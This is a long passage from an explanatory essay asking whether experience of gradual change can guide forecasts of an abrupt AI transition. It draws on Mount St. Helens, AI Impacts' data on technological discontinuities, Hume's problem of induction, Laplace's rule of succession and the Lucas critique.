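# Whether past experience of gradual change can guide thinking about abrupt technological change

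## The argument and the ideas it rests on

People form expectations about the future largely by extending patterns they have already seen. Whether this works for artificial intelligence (AI) is disputed, because some researchers expect an abrupt AI transition. The AI transition is the period in which AI comes to do much or most of the work that human minds now do. One argument is that past experience, which is mostly of gradual change, is a poor guide to an abrupt transition. Psychologists, philosophers, historians and economists have all studied parts of this question, often without considering AI.

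### A pattern that broke

In 1926, Harry R. Truman settled at Spirit Lake, at the foot of the volcano Mount St. Helens in Washington State, and he ran a resort there for the rest of his life. On March 20, 1980, an earthquake shook the mountain, and a week later it erupted steam and ash, its first eruption in 123 years. Officials urged Truman, then 83, to leave. He answered that "the mountain will never hurt me," and told reporters that after 50 years in a place, "you either know your country or you're stupid" (Rousso, 2023, *Truman, Harry R. (1896-1980)*). On May 18, the north side of the mountain collapsed, and the explosion and landslide that followed killed him and buried the lodge.

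Truman had other reasons to stay. His wife had died in 1975, and he told a state patrol officer that he would drink himself to death if he moved to the lowlands. He also admitted that the earthquakes frightened him. But the forecast he gave the press simply extended 50 safe years into the future. That forecast had a good record, since anyone who had predicted each morning since 1926 that the mountain would do no harm that day would have been right close to 20,000 times.

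### The argument in steps

The argument about AI runs as follows:

1. People learn what to expect by noticing what stays the same.
2. They judge badly when a pattern breaks.
3. An AI transition may be such a break.
4. So past experience is a poor guide to an AI transition.

Few people would dispute Premise 1 as a rough description. Premise 2 is a claim about how people perform, and AI offers an example. In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion at the board game Go. Professional players studied those games before the program played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. According to an account from the University of Toronto, they gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10 percent chance of winning each game. It won four of the five. If the games were independent, even a 10 percent chance of winning each one would imply only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning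 at least four. The professionals had a fair picture of the October program, but AlphaGo had kept playing in the months since.

Neither story shows how often people fail in this way. Both are memorable because the pattern broke, and people rarely write up the many times a resident or a Go player correctly expected it to continue. Premise 2 needs support from experiments that include both cases where the pattern breaks and cases where it continues.

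Premise 3 concerns AI rather than people. A break might be a sudden jump, a lasting change of pace, or the arrival of something that the old measures do not describe. The usual reason for expecting one is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual task would also outdo people at designing machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion."

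Good thought this outcome "unquestionable." In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats it as an open question that turns on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. He borrows a measure from nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces. If the corresponding figure for AI is below one, each round of improvement yields less than the last, progress fades and life goes on much as before. If the figure is slightly above one, AI takes over a growing share of the world's mental work and economic growth gradually speeds up. If it is far above one, and an AI can reinvest its gains quickly, for instance by rewriting its own software, its abilities grow much faster than human abilities ever have.

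The middle case does not fit neatly into either gradual or abrupt change. Yudkowsky describes it as a continuous rise in the growth rate, but his example, from the economist Robin Hanson, ends with a world economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year, compared with roughly fifteen years when he wrote. Change could happen without any single jump and still be well outside anything people have experienced.

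Premise 3 also contains the word "may," and the conclusion should keep it. The premises show only that past experience may be a poor guide. This weaker conclusion is still uncomfortable, because a run of ordinary years looks the same whether or not an abrupt change is coming.

### What the conclusion can mean

The argument is easier or harder to defend depending on what "past experience" covers. The conclusion can mean that personal experience is a bad basis for judging an AI transition. It can mean that the written record is misleading too, including the history and statistics of times that nobody alive remembers. Or it can mean that no inference from the past works, not even reasoning from well-understood causes. The Mount St. Helens example separates these three readings fairly clearly, because other people were forecasting the same eruption by means other than personal experience.

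Truman relied on personal experience, and it failed him. Geologists had a much longer record in the layers of ash and rock that earlier eruptions had left. Crandell, Mullineaux and Rubin (1975), in *Mount St. Helens volcano*, used some 4,000 years of this record to forecast another eruption, "perhaps within the next few decades." Three years later, in *Potential Hazards from Future Eruptions of Mount St. Helens Volcano, Washington*, Crandell and Mullineaux (1978) counted five or six quiet intervals of about two to five centuries over 4,500 years, and twelve more of one or two centuries. By that record, the long quiet that reassured Truman was ordinary. They judged an eruption likely within a hundred years and possible before the end of the century, and the volcano erupted two years after they published.

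The record was therefore a better guide than personal experience to timing, but it was misleading about size. Crandell and Mullineaux stated that their forecast assumed eruptions of roughly the same frequency, kinds and scale as before. Wright, Driedger and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a volcanic risk management system at Mount St. Helens*, report that the flows of hot gas and rock and the fall of ash came fairly close to what scientists had forecast. The landslide and the sideways explosion, or lateral blast, went far beyond the zones drawn for the largest event. The volcano had produced smaller lateral blasts before. Crandell and Hoblitt (1986), in *Lateral blasts at Mount St. Helens and hazard zonation*, estimate that the stronger of two blasts about 1,200 years ago threw debris at least 10 km and covered about 50 square kilometers. The 1980 blast reached 28 km and struck about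 550 square kilometers.

The case of Mount St. Helens counts against the claim that no inference from the past works. In April 1980 scientists saw the north side of the mountain bulging outward. They reasoned from the cause, rising molten rock, to a likely effect, and on April 14 they warned the public that a large landslide might reach Spirit Lake. They relied little on how often such landslides had happened there before. The warning was only partly successful, because the scientists also expected the slope to creep faster before it gave way, as slopes had before other notable landslides. According to Wright and colleagues, it did not.

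The 1980 collapse and blast at Mount St. Helens had a precedent in 1956 at Bezymianny, a volcano in Kamchatka in the Russian Far East, with no people or cameras nearby. The US Geological Survey's *25 years later, what have we learned from Mount St. Helens?* (2005) notes that scientists fully recognized what had happened at Bezymianny only after 1980. With better instruments and a better grasp of the mechanism, they then predicted 14 eruptions of lava at Mount St. Helens between 1980 and 1986, each days to weeks before it happened.

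A volcano is a favorable case for learning from the past because it erupts repeatedly under the same physics, whereas an AI transition might happen only once. The volcano example therefore cannot settle which version of the conclusion holds for AI, but it does show that evidence for one version may not support another. Evidence from experiments on how people react to changing signals is relevant to the version about personal experience, while data on economic growth and earlier technologies is relevant to the version about the written record. The sweeping version depends on whether anything known about causes, such as how research effort turns into better machines, would still hold during the transition.

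The sweeping version also undermines its own premises 1 and 2, which are generalizations about people based on how they have behaved. Someone who rejects every inference from the past has to give up those premises too.

### Base rates and the two views

When forecasters compare a new case with a set of past cases, they call that set the reference class. The base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in that class. Forecasters take the outside view when they predict from the statistics of similar past cases, and the inside view when they predict from the details and causes of the case at hand.

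The standard example comes from a team, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. Margin Notes, a website of reading notes, gives the figures from his account. After a year of good progress, the team estimated that it needed two more years. This was an inside view, based on its own plan and pace. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. This was the outside view, with the similar teams as the reference class and 40 percent as the base rate of failure. The expert also rated their own team slightly below average. The project took eight years, and nobody ever used the curriculum.

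The simplest form of the outside view needs no theory of the project. *The outside view*, a set of course notes, describes a forecast that equals the average result for the reference class. Planners have turned this into a working method, and *From Nobel Prize to project management* traces its first use in project management to a tram line in Edinburgh.

The curriculum story complicates premise 1. If people simply extended past patterns, the expert would have started from the earlier teams, whose history he already knew. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, instead find a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The premise and this finding are compatible if people rely heavily on their own experience and little on other people's. Truman fits that description, since he relied on his own five decades of experience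 and gave no weight to the geologists' record of forty-five centuries. If so, people can consider too little of the past as well as trust it too much, and looking at more history would help correct the first error.

Neither view is always better. At Mount St. Helens, the outside view gave the timing, and the inside view, based on the bulge, gave the side of the mountain that would fail. Yudkowsky grants that the outside view works well for Christmas shopping, because this year's shopping closely resembles last year's. He expects it to do worse when a new case differs from past cases more than they differ from one another.

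He also points to an earlier difficulty, which is choosing the reference class. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares the arrival of machine superintelligence with Moore's law, the steady doubling in the number of transistors on a chip. Hanson compares it with the arrival of farming and of industry. A commenter in an online discussion put it among "beliefs in coming of a new world," a class with a success rate of zero. Each could claim to be taking the outside view, but their forecasts have almost nothing in common.

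### The main answers

Three answers to the argument have serious defenders. The continuity answer is that even very important technologies enter ordinary life step by step, while people and institutions adapt, and that AI will do the same. The answer from past breaks is that history already contains abrupt changes, and we can use how often they happened and how they unfolded as evidence about another one. The no-precedent answer is that no past case can support a confident forecast of where an AI transition will lead, because the change would be new in kind or because nobody could foresee the results of earlier radical changes either.

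*AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from ITIF, a US think tank on technology policy, argues for continuity. An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Whether AI Ultimately Expands or Constrains Human Agency* (2026) likewise expects "far more continuity than rupture" over the next decade. Hanson draws lessons from past breaks. In the post that Yudkowsky quotes, he counts perhaps four occasions when a faster mode of growth appeared with little warning. The theorist of history Zoltán Boldizsár Simon treats some expected technological changes as unprecedented. The economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks hardly anyone is ready for fast-moving history, reaches the no-precedent answer from historical examples. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he recommends "radical agnosticism" because nobody at the start of printing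 or of fossil fuels had much idea of the changes to come.

These positions disagree with the argument at different steps. Defenders of continuity reject premise 3 or think it improbable. Those who study past breaks can accept all three premises and still deny that the written record misleads, because they think the problem is looking at too little of it. Those who believe in an unprecedented transition accept the conclusion, though not necessarily in its broadest form. Cowen cannot accept that form, because he bases his agnosticism on past technologies and allows that people can predict the short-term effects of such technologies, though imperfectly.

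## What makes a technological change discontinuous

A technological change is discontinuous when it departs too far from an earlier trend to be a plausible continuation of it. Each trend tracks a particular measure, such as speed, size or cost, so the same invention can be a discontinuity on one measure and ordinary progress on another.

### Jumps in level, changes in rate and changes of kind

A jump in level is a sudden gain worth many years of progress at the previous rate. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. Shipbuilders did not continue increasing ship size from that new level. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists the *Great Eastern* at 18,915 gross tons and the *City of Paris*, a liner completed some thirty years later, at only 10,499.

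A change in rate is a lasting shift to faster or slower progress, with or without a jump in level. The land speed record was rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year shortly before jet-propelled cars arrived, and by 164 shortly afterwards. Yet no car was ever more than ten years ahead of a single straight line drawn through all the records. These figures come from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) by AI Impacts, a research project on how AI is likely to develop.

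A change of kind is the arrival of something that the old measures were not designed to describe. Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week, so anyone could track the speed of news by tracking the speed of ships. Then a telegraph cable crossed the ocean, and ship speeds no longer showed how fast news could travel.

A broader measure, such as the time a short message takes to cross the Atlantic by any means, avoids this problem. On that measure the change of kind becomes a jump in level, and AI Impacts puts the first cable 2,085 years ahead of the earlier trend. But the result depends on the length of the message. According to Grace (2020), who reported the results for AI Impacts, the cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a text of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. It is also much easier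 to think of the right measure once the cable exists.

### How AI Impacts measured jumps

The researchers took a series of records, such as the longest bridge span at each date, and worked out how fast the record had been rising. For each new record they asked how long the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain, and then subtracted the time that had actually passed:

years ahead of trend = (gain ÷ previous gain per year) − years since the last record

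In their example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. A new version reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took only five, so the new version is 95 years ahead of the trend. For a trend that grows by a steady percentage, the calculation uses ratios instead of differences. If a quantity has been doubling every 50 years, a sudden quadrupling equals 100 years of progress.

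Subtracting expected progress rules out some changes that would feel abrupt to anyone living through them. If a technology stands still for a hundred years and then makes a hundred years of expected progress at once, the method does not count the change as a discontinuity.

Measuring a discontinuity takes only simple arithmetic, but deciding what the old trend was requires judgment. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers treated trends as straight lines or steady percentage growth unless the data very clearly had another shape, and did not generally look for better-fitting curves. They also decided where each trend began. When progress sped up, they usually waited for two fast results in a row before adopting the new pace as the trend.

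AI Impacts recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large." Many of these were less surprising than they sound, because the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to predict the next point. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and AI Impacts calls those that did "robust." Only robust jumps are discontinuities in the sense defined above.

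### What the 38 trends contained

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Ten events produced a clear jump on at least one measure, equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
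| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
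| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Grace found another 53 events with smaller or less clear jumps. Five were clear jumps of ten to a hundred years, and the other 48 were departures from trends too uncertain for the departure to mean much. Grace warns that much of the data is unreliable, but would be surprised if better work changed the list of ten by more than three entries.

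Large, clear jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1 percent per trend per year. At that rate, a forecaster who predicts every year that a trend will have no such jump is right 999 times in a thousand, but has roughly a 10 percent chance of missing one over a century. Those misses matter because such jumps supplied about 14 percent of the total progress in an average trend.

The 0.1 percent rate is a rough estimate, calculated by averaging each trend's own rate. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives about 0.02 percent instead, but AI Impacts notes that this figure depends heavily on how many thousands of early years, with poor data, one includes.

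Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, clear jump. This is at best an upper bound for technology in general, because the researchers looked for abrupt cases. They gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by searching for images of graphs with sudden rises. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. The figure could also be too low, because they studied some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

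Sempere (2020), in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid the selection problem by starting with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that was not compiled with discontinuities in mind. Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 seemed "big." Sempere guessed that a third of those would pass the AI Impacts test, which gives four in 50, or roughly 10 percent when rounded up generously. This estimate depends mostly on the guess of a third, and Sempere based the judgments mainly on each technology's Wikipedia entry. An AI Impacts researcher replied that broad entries such as robotics cover many separate technologies, so the chance for any single one should be even lower.

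Jumps were also more common in some kinds of measure than in others. The 16 AI Impacts trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, including unclear ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. AI Impacts found no large jumps in the six trends that came closer to a product's main purpose, such as the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day. This gives some support to the continuity answer, since a technology's general usefulness may change more smoothly than any one of its features. But six trends is a small sample, and broad measures of value are hard to construct, so jumps in them are easier to miss.

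Two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years or more. One was the strength of the best chess program each year from 1984 to 2018. The other was error rates in an image-recognition contest, which a program called AlexNet won by a wide margin in 2012. The contest had only two earlier years of results, barely enough to establish a trend. Both series end before the language models that now dominate the field.

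AI Impacts has since revised some of these pages without changing the main findings. Its overview had the same totals when last updated in March 2021, and its page on ships, revised in October 2022, still puts the *Great Eastern* 400 years ahead.

### Jumps that someone could have foreseen

A jump in one trend can come from steady progress in another. Atlantic passenger liners gradually became faster over about eighty years, and there are many speed records from 1841 to 1909 because shipping lines competed for the unofficial Blue Riband title. In June 1919, the British aviators John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. AI Impacts calculates their average speed at 106 knots, about four times that of the fastest liner.

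Aircraft themselves had not improved so suddenly. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' 1903 airplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early airplanes flew hundreds of feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles. For sixteen years aircraft gained both speed and range, but the added speed did not affect the Atlantic record because no airplane could make the crossing. Once an airplane had enough range, the record reflected all of the added speed at once.

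A forecast made in 1918 by extending the record of ship speeds would have been badly wrong about the fastest Atlantic crossing in 1919. But anyone following aircraft would have known that they were already faster than ships and that their range was increasing. Some people evidently did know, since the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, had offered a large prize for a flight across the Atlantic, suspended it during the war, and had several teams competing for it afterwards.

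The intercontinental ballistic missile followed the same pattern, with less room for a slow start. A ballistic missile fires its engines only at the beginning of its flight and then coasts, so its range depends on its speed. Grace estimates that a missile needs to reach about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. Rockets could improve gradually, but the first one able to make the crossing had to be far faster than any airplane of the 1950s. The Soviet R-7 flew successfully in August 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts its speed at about 10,000 knots, some 500 years ahead of the trend for weapons crossing the Atlantic, though the exact figure is very uncertain. Until then, weapons had crossed the ocean only on piloted vehicles, so their trend had been identical to the one for passengers.

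People who followed rockets expected this more than a decade ahead. In April 1945, the American aeronautical scientist H. L. Dryden wrote in *Present State of the Guided Missile Art* that he expected the next war to open with missiles launched from perhaps 1,000 to 3,000 miles away. Around the same time, a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán judged intercontinental missiles feasible. Other scientists had dismissed them as impractical, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward New Horizons*.

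People who foresaw the missile still had to decide what to do about it. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts that the US Air Force preferred winged, jet-propelled missiles and canceled its main ballistic project in 1947. That year, General Thomas Power predicted that only subsonic bombers would do long-range bombing for the next ten years. He had good reasons, since atomic bombs weighed five tons and a missile fired 5,000 miles might land 75 miles from its target. His prediction held almost exactly, as the R-7 flew ten years later. A planner in 1947 needed to know both the direction of change, which Dryden got right, and its pace, which Power got right.

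These examples make foresight look easier than it was. Historians know which trend crossed the threshold, but an observer in 1910 had to guess which of several new technologies would keep improving. Nobody has counted the trends that looked as promising as aviation and then stalled.

Other jumps came with much less warning. A superconductor is a material that carries electricity with no resistance below a certain temperature. From 1911 onwards, researchers found materials that superconducted at gradually higher temperatures, raising the record by about 0.41 degrees Celsius a year. Physicists understood the leading theory, published in 1957, to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, or −243 °C. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, and a year later a related material did so above 90 kelvin. Both the trend and the leading theory were misleading,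 and the only clear warning was the ceramic found a year earlier.

The superconductor record then kept climbing, at an average of 5.7 degrees a year. This combination of a jump and a faster rate seems to be common. In a rough count that Grace says may be slightly off, the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. If the relationship is real, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon, and someone who dismisses it as a freak result and returns to the old trend will underestimate both the level and the rate of later progress.

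*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa 2022) draws a similar lesson from the AI Impacts cases. The first version of a new technology usually has little practical use. The first Atlantic telegraph cable, for example, failed within weeks. Later versions tend to improve quickly, which Korzekwa attributes to the many easy improvements the first version leaves undone. Computer hardware is one exception, since its progress stayed smooth even as one underlying technology replaced another. Korzekwa gave about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the proposed patterns is mostly wrong.

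### One ship on several curves

The *Great Eastern* is another exception, since no faster trend followed it. It also shows how much the size of a jump can depend on the curve a researcher draws through the earlier data.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* assumed that ship size had been growing by a steady percentage and found the *Great Eastern* 416 years ahead of the trend by tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead by weight. AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships of all types, so it used the largest warships of the British Royal Navy. This is a reasonable substitute, because the biggest ship in the world three years before the *Great Eastern* was only slightly bigger than the biggest warships.

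A sixfold gain equals 416 years of progress only if earlier growth was a little over 0.4 percent a year. In the same data, the Navy's record tonnage grew faster between 1804 and 1852, by about 0.8 percent a year. At that rate, the *Great Eastern* would be a little over 200 years ahead of the trend, so starting the trend later cuts the size of the jump, measured in years, by about half.

Fitting a different type of curve removes nearly all of the discontinuity. The warship data fit a hyperbola, which rises faster and faster until it becomes infinite at a definite date. AI Impacts found that one divided by the cube of the tonnage fell in a roughly straight line that would reach zero, making the tonnage infinite, in about 1869. On this curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years ahead by tonnage, or 13 by weight. Even a much larger ship could hardly have been further ahead, because the curve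 implied that ships of any size would exist within about 11 years.

The hyperbola fit the warship data better than the usual method did. It left no jumps of more than ten years, while the usual method found eleven in tonnage alone. But its forecast was absurd, and ship size must have stopped following the curve before 1869. AI Impacts does not know why the data had this shape. A good fit to past data therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible forecast, which matters for any growth that seems to accelerate toward infinity, including the growth of the world economy in some accounts.

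A third approach is to measure how long others took to catch up. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* notes that no ship exceeded the length of the *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, until 1899, which put it 41 years ahead. This method doesn't require fitting a curve to earlier progress, but it can only be used in hindsight.

It is not entirely clear why Brunel's ship was so large. It made innovative use of iron but lost a great deal of money. Its first American voyage brought in $120,000, while the company had expected $700,000. Korzekwa remarks that many size records for ships and buildings were set mainly because somebody had the means and desire to build something big using existing materials and methods. Such a jump reflects a decision to spend, so a forecaster trying to anticipate it would have learned more from Brunel's plans and backers than from the history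 of shipbuilding.

### When history looks continuous

How discontinuous a change appears can depend as much on the measure used as on how the technology progressed. The Eiffel Tower, completed in 1889, was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, because that record had barely risen since the pyramids. It was 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure standing at the time.

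The choice of scale also affects how discontinuous a change looks. Sempere studied the time needed to travel around the world, which the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin cut to under two hours in 1961. His flight was one year ahead of the trend when measured in hours saved, but 27.5 years ahead when measured in halvings of the travel time. The first measure makes the flight seem ordinary, but it relies on a straight-line trend that would soon have predicted negative travel times.

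Whether a change looks discontinuous also depends on the time scale. Korzekwa notes that the speed of Atlantic crossings doubled over about 300 years of sail, doubled again in about 50 years of steam, and doubled twice more in under 40 years of flight. Over five centuries, these speeds form a curve that bends upward, but the individual records show a break where airplanes replaced ships. Sempere makes the same observation about trips around the world, and adds that nobody could have predicted rockets by extending the gains in ship speed. The long curve was fairly smooth because new kinds of vehicle kept arriving, and each one invalidated forecasts based on the previous kind.

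So "history is continuous" and "history is full of breaks" can both accurately describe the same events. Anyone who defends continuity or predicts an abrupt AI transition needs to specify what will change smoothly or abruptly, compared with which earlier trend, and over what period. The discussion under Sempere's 2020 post shows how this problem arises for AI. Sempere had suggested that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released that year, might be a discontinuity. It was ten times the size of a Microsoft model that had been the largest a few months earlier. One commenter answered that GPT-3's ability to predict text had improved about as much as known regularities implied. Another replied that a model could be on trend in predicting text and still be a jump in reasoning or in writing code.

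Another commenter thought the distinction "almost completely useless" for judging the risks of AI, because with enough hindsight and enough variables a researcher can make almost anything look continuous. The commenter suggested asking instead whether the effects were discontinuous for other large groups and the decisions they had to make. The Aztecs, for example, experienced large ships as an abrupt change, even though European shipbuilders may have developed them gradually.

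The Atlantic flight supports part of this complaint. Aircraft range increased smoothly, which gave anyone who followed aviation years to prepare but did not help a shipping line that ignored it. Whether a change is abrupt for a group depends partly on which trends that group watches, and the argument from past experience is strongest against people who watch only the trend they already know.

Sempere estimated a 30 percent chance that AI would undergo a large, clear jump at some point, starting from the 10 percent for technologies in general and adjusting upward by intuition. Sempere added that one might argue such probabilities apply only while humans do the research.

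## Why a pattern stops being evidence when its causes change

Sempere's last caveat, that figures drawn from past technologies might apply only while humans do the research, illustrates a general problem with using trends as evidence. A trend is a record of what some process has produced. A regime is a period in which that process stays the same, and a regime shift is a change in the process itself, rather than an unusual result from the old one. A longer record usually supports a better forecast within a regime, but after a regime shift even a long and regular record may describe a process that no longer exists.

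Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether past experience can ever support a forecast. In the 1970s an economist raised a narrower objection that applies more directly to AI.

### Hume's problem and Russell's chicken

The Scottish philosopher David Hume set out the general doubt in 1739. Bread has always nourished people, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. Hume asked what reasoning leads them from that experience to that expectation. According to Henderson's reconstruction in *The Problem of Induction*, the step assumes that nature is uniform, meaning that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure logic cannot establish this, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from experience to the future already assumes that the future will resemble the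 past.

Hume thought people would keep forming expectations even after they saw the difficulty, because the expectations come from custom, or habit. Someone who has always found flame and heat together expects heat on seeing a flame, and no reasoning can produce or prevent this expectation. Premise 1 of the argument about AI is a modern version of the same observation.

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the best-known example in *On Induction*, a chapter of a book he published in 1912. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell remarked that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have helped the chicken. He also argued that we have experience only of "past futures," while the question concerns "future futures," so it doesn't answer Hume to say that the future has always resembled the past, as people expected.

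The chicken's case raises both a general doubt about all expectations and a specific doubt about its expectation of being fed. The general doubt, Hume's problem, applies equally to every forecast, so it gives no more reason to distrust economic trends during an AI transition than to doubt that stones will fall tomorrow. The specific doubt arises because the chicken's meals depended on a farmer's plans, which it knew nothing about. The argument about AI needs a specific doubt like this, based on some reason to think that whatever sustained the old pattern will change.

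Russell also pointed out that a forecast can fail even when the reasoning behind it was sound. Someone who had seen many white swans could reasonably conclude that all swans were probably white, even though some are black. A person who also knew that color varies widely within many animal species would have had reason to be less confident. How far to trust a pattern therefore depends partly on knowledge from outside the pattern.

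### Which pattern continues

Someone who grants that the future will resemble the past still has to say in what respect. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented word, "grue." *A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2003) gives a version in which a thing is grue if it is green when examined before a certain time, and blue otherwise. Suppose that time is the start of 2100. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue. The same stones therefore support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue," but the two generalizations predict different colors for an emerald first examined in 2100.

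Grue looks like a trick because its definition mentions a date, but ordinary numbers raise the same difficulty. Norton (2022), in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, asks what follows 1, 3, 5, 7. The next number is 9 if these are the odd numbers, and 11 if they are the odd primes with 1 included. They are also the first decimal digits of 359/2645, where the next digit is 2. Norton gives a family of formulas that fit as well, of which the simplest is

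(2*n* − 1) + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)

The sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 could continue with 9, as the odd numbers do. It also fits the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4), which gives 33 as the fifth number because the product is zero only for the first four. The four numbers alone don't favor 9, 33 or any other continuation. Predicting 9 with confidence requires knowing what produced them, for example that they are the right-hand page numbers of a book rather than draws from a lottery machine.

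In a post from a 2008 debate, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky points out that the history of Moore's law fits several descriptions. Computing power could be growing with calendar time. It could be growing with money, since companies have invested exponentially more in factories and research. Or it could depend on the efforts of human researchers who think at a certain speed. As long as budgets keep growing steadily and human brains stay the same, these descriptions predict the same growth, so data on past chips cannot show which is right. Their predictions would differ if investment stopped growing or if researchers began to think much faster.

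A forecast of "continuity" is therefore incomplete until the forecaster says what will continue. A doubling every 18 months is one kind of continuity, and a steady amount of progress from each hour of research is another. If researchers began to do far more research each month, the two could not both hold.

### What an unbroken record is worth

Suppose a forecaster has settled on a pattern and wants to know how much its past reliability is worth. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out an answer in the eighteenth century, now called the rule of succession. It assumes that every period has the same chance of a break, and that a break in one period does not affect the others. Nobody knows what the chance is, and before seeing any data the forecaster treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* periods without a break, the chance that the next period also has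 none is

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

If that period passes without a break, the chance for the one after it is (*n* + 2) ÷ (*n* + 3), and so on. Multiplying these fractions together cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, so the chance of no break in the next *m* periods is

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

A trend that has lasted 200 years has a 201 ÷ 251, or about 80 percent, chance of lasting another 50. The chance that it breaks in the next year is only about 0.5 percent, but the chance that it breaks within 50 years is about 20 percent. These estimates depend heavily on the length of the record. A trend that has lasted 50 years has only about an even chance of lasting 50 more, while one that has lasted 1,000 years has a 95 percent chance.

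The calculation treats every year as alike, which is the point in dispute about AI. Someone who expects machines to take over research does not think the same process governs 1850 and 2030, while someone who expects AI to spread like earlier technologies may think the comparison is fair. The rule cannot settle their disagreement, because they have to decide whether the years are alike before they can use it. The 20 percent figure assumes that nothing relevant has changed, so the real chance could be higher or lower.

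The rule's treatment of ignorance is also questionable. With no record at all, it gives a chance of only 1 in 51 that the next 50 periods will pass without a break, because it treats every total from 0 to 50 breaks as equally likely. This makes a break nearly certain without any evidence. Norton describes a general form of this error, in which a forecaster who knows nothing about a long list of possible outcomes gives each one a small probability, and so becomes nearly certain that any particular outcome will not happen. Norton argues that probabilities express support for a conclusion only where facts justify using them, such as the fact that someone drew a sample at random.

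Laplace saw that knowing the causes of a pattern could outweigh a count of how often it had held. From 5,000 years of sunrises, he put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1, but he added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood what regulates the days and seasons. Knowledge of causes can also make a break in the pattern more likely than the count implies. At Mount St. Helens, applying Laplace's rule to 123 quiet years would have given a chance of about 0.8 percent of an eruption in the following year. The rule would have given the same figure after the earthquakes of March 1980 began, although they were a sign that something under the mountain had changed.

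### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that an observed pattern may fail once the conditions that produced it change, an objection known as the Lucas critique. His main example was the Phillips curve, a relationship in which higher inflation went with lower unemployment. It seemed to let governments reduce unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation.

The usual explanation of the Phillips curve is that if prices rise faster than workers expected when they agreed to their wages, labor becomes cheaper in real terms and employers hire more people. Suppose unemployment is 5 percent when inflation matches expectations, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers it by one point. If everyone expects 2 percent inflation and the central bank allows 4 percent, unemployment falls to 3 percent. But after a while at 4 percent inflation, people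 come to expect it and bargain for wages to match. Unemployment then returns to 5 percent, while inflation stays at 4 percent.

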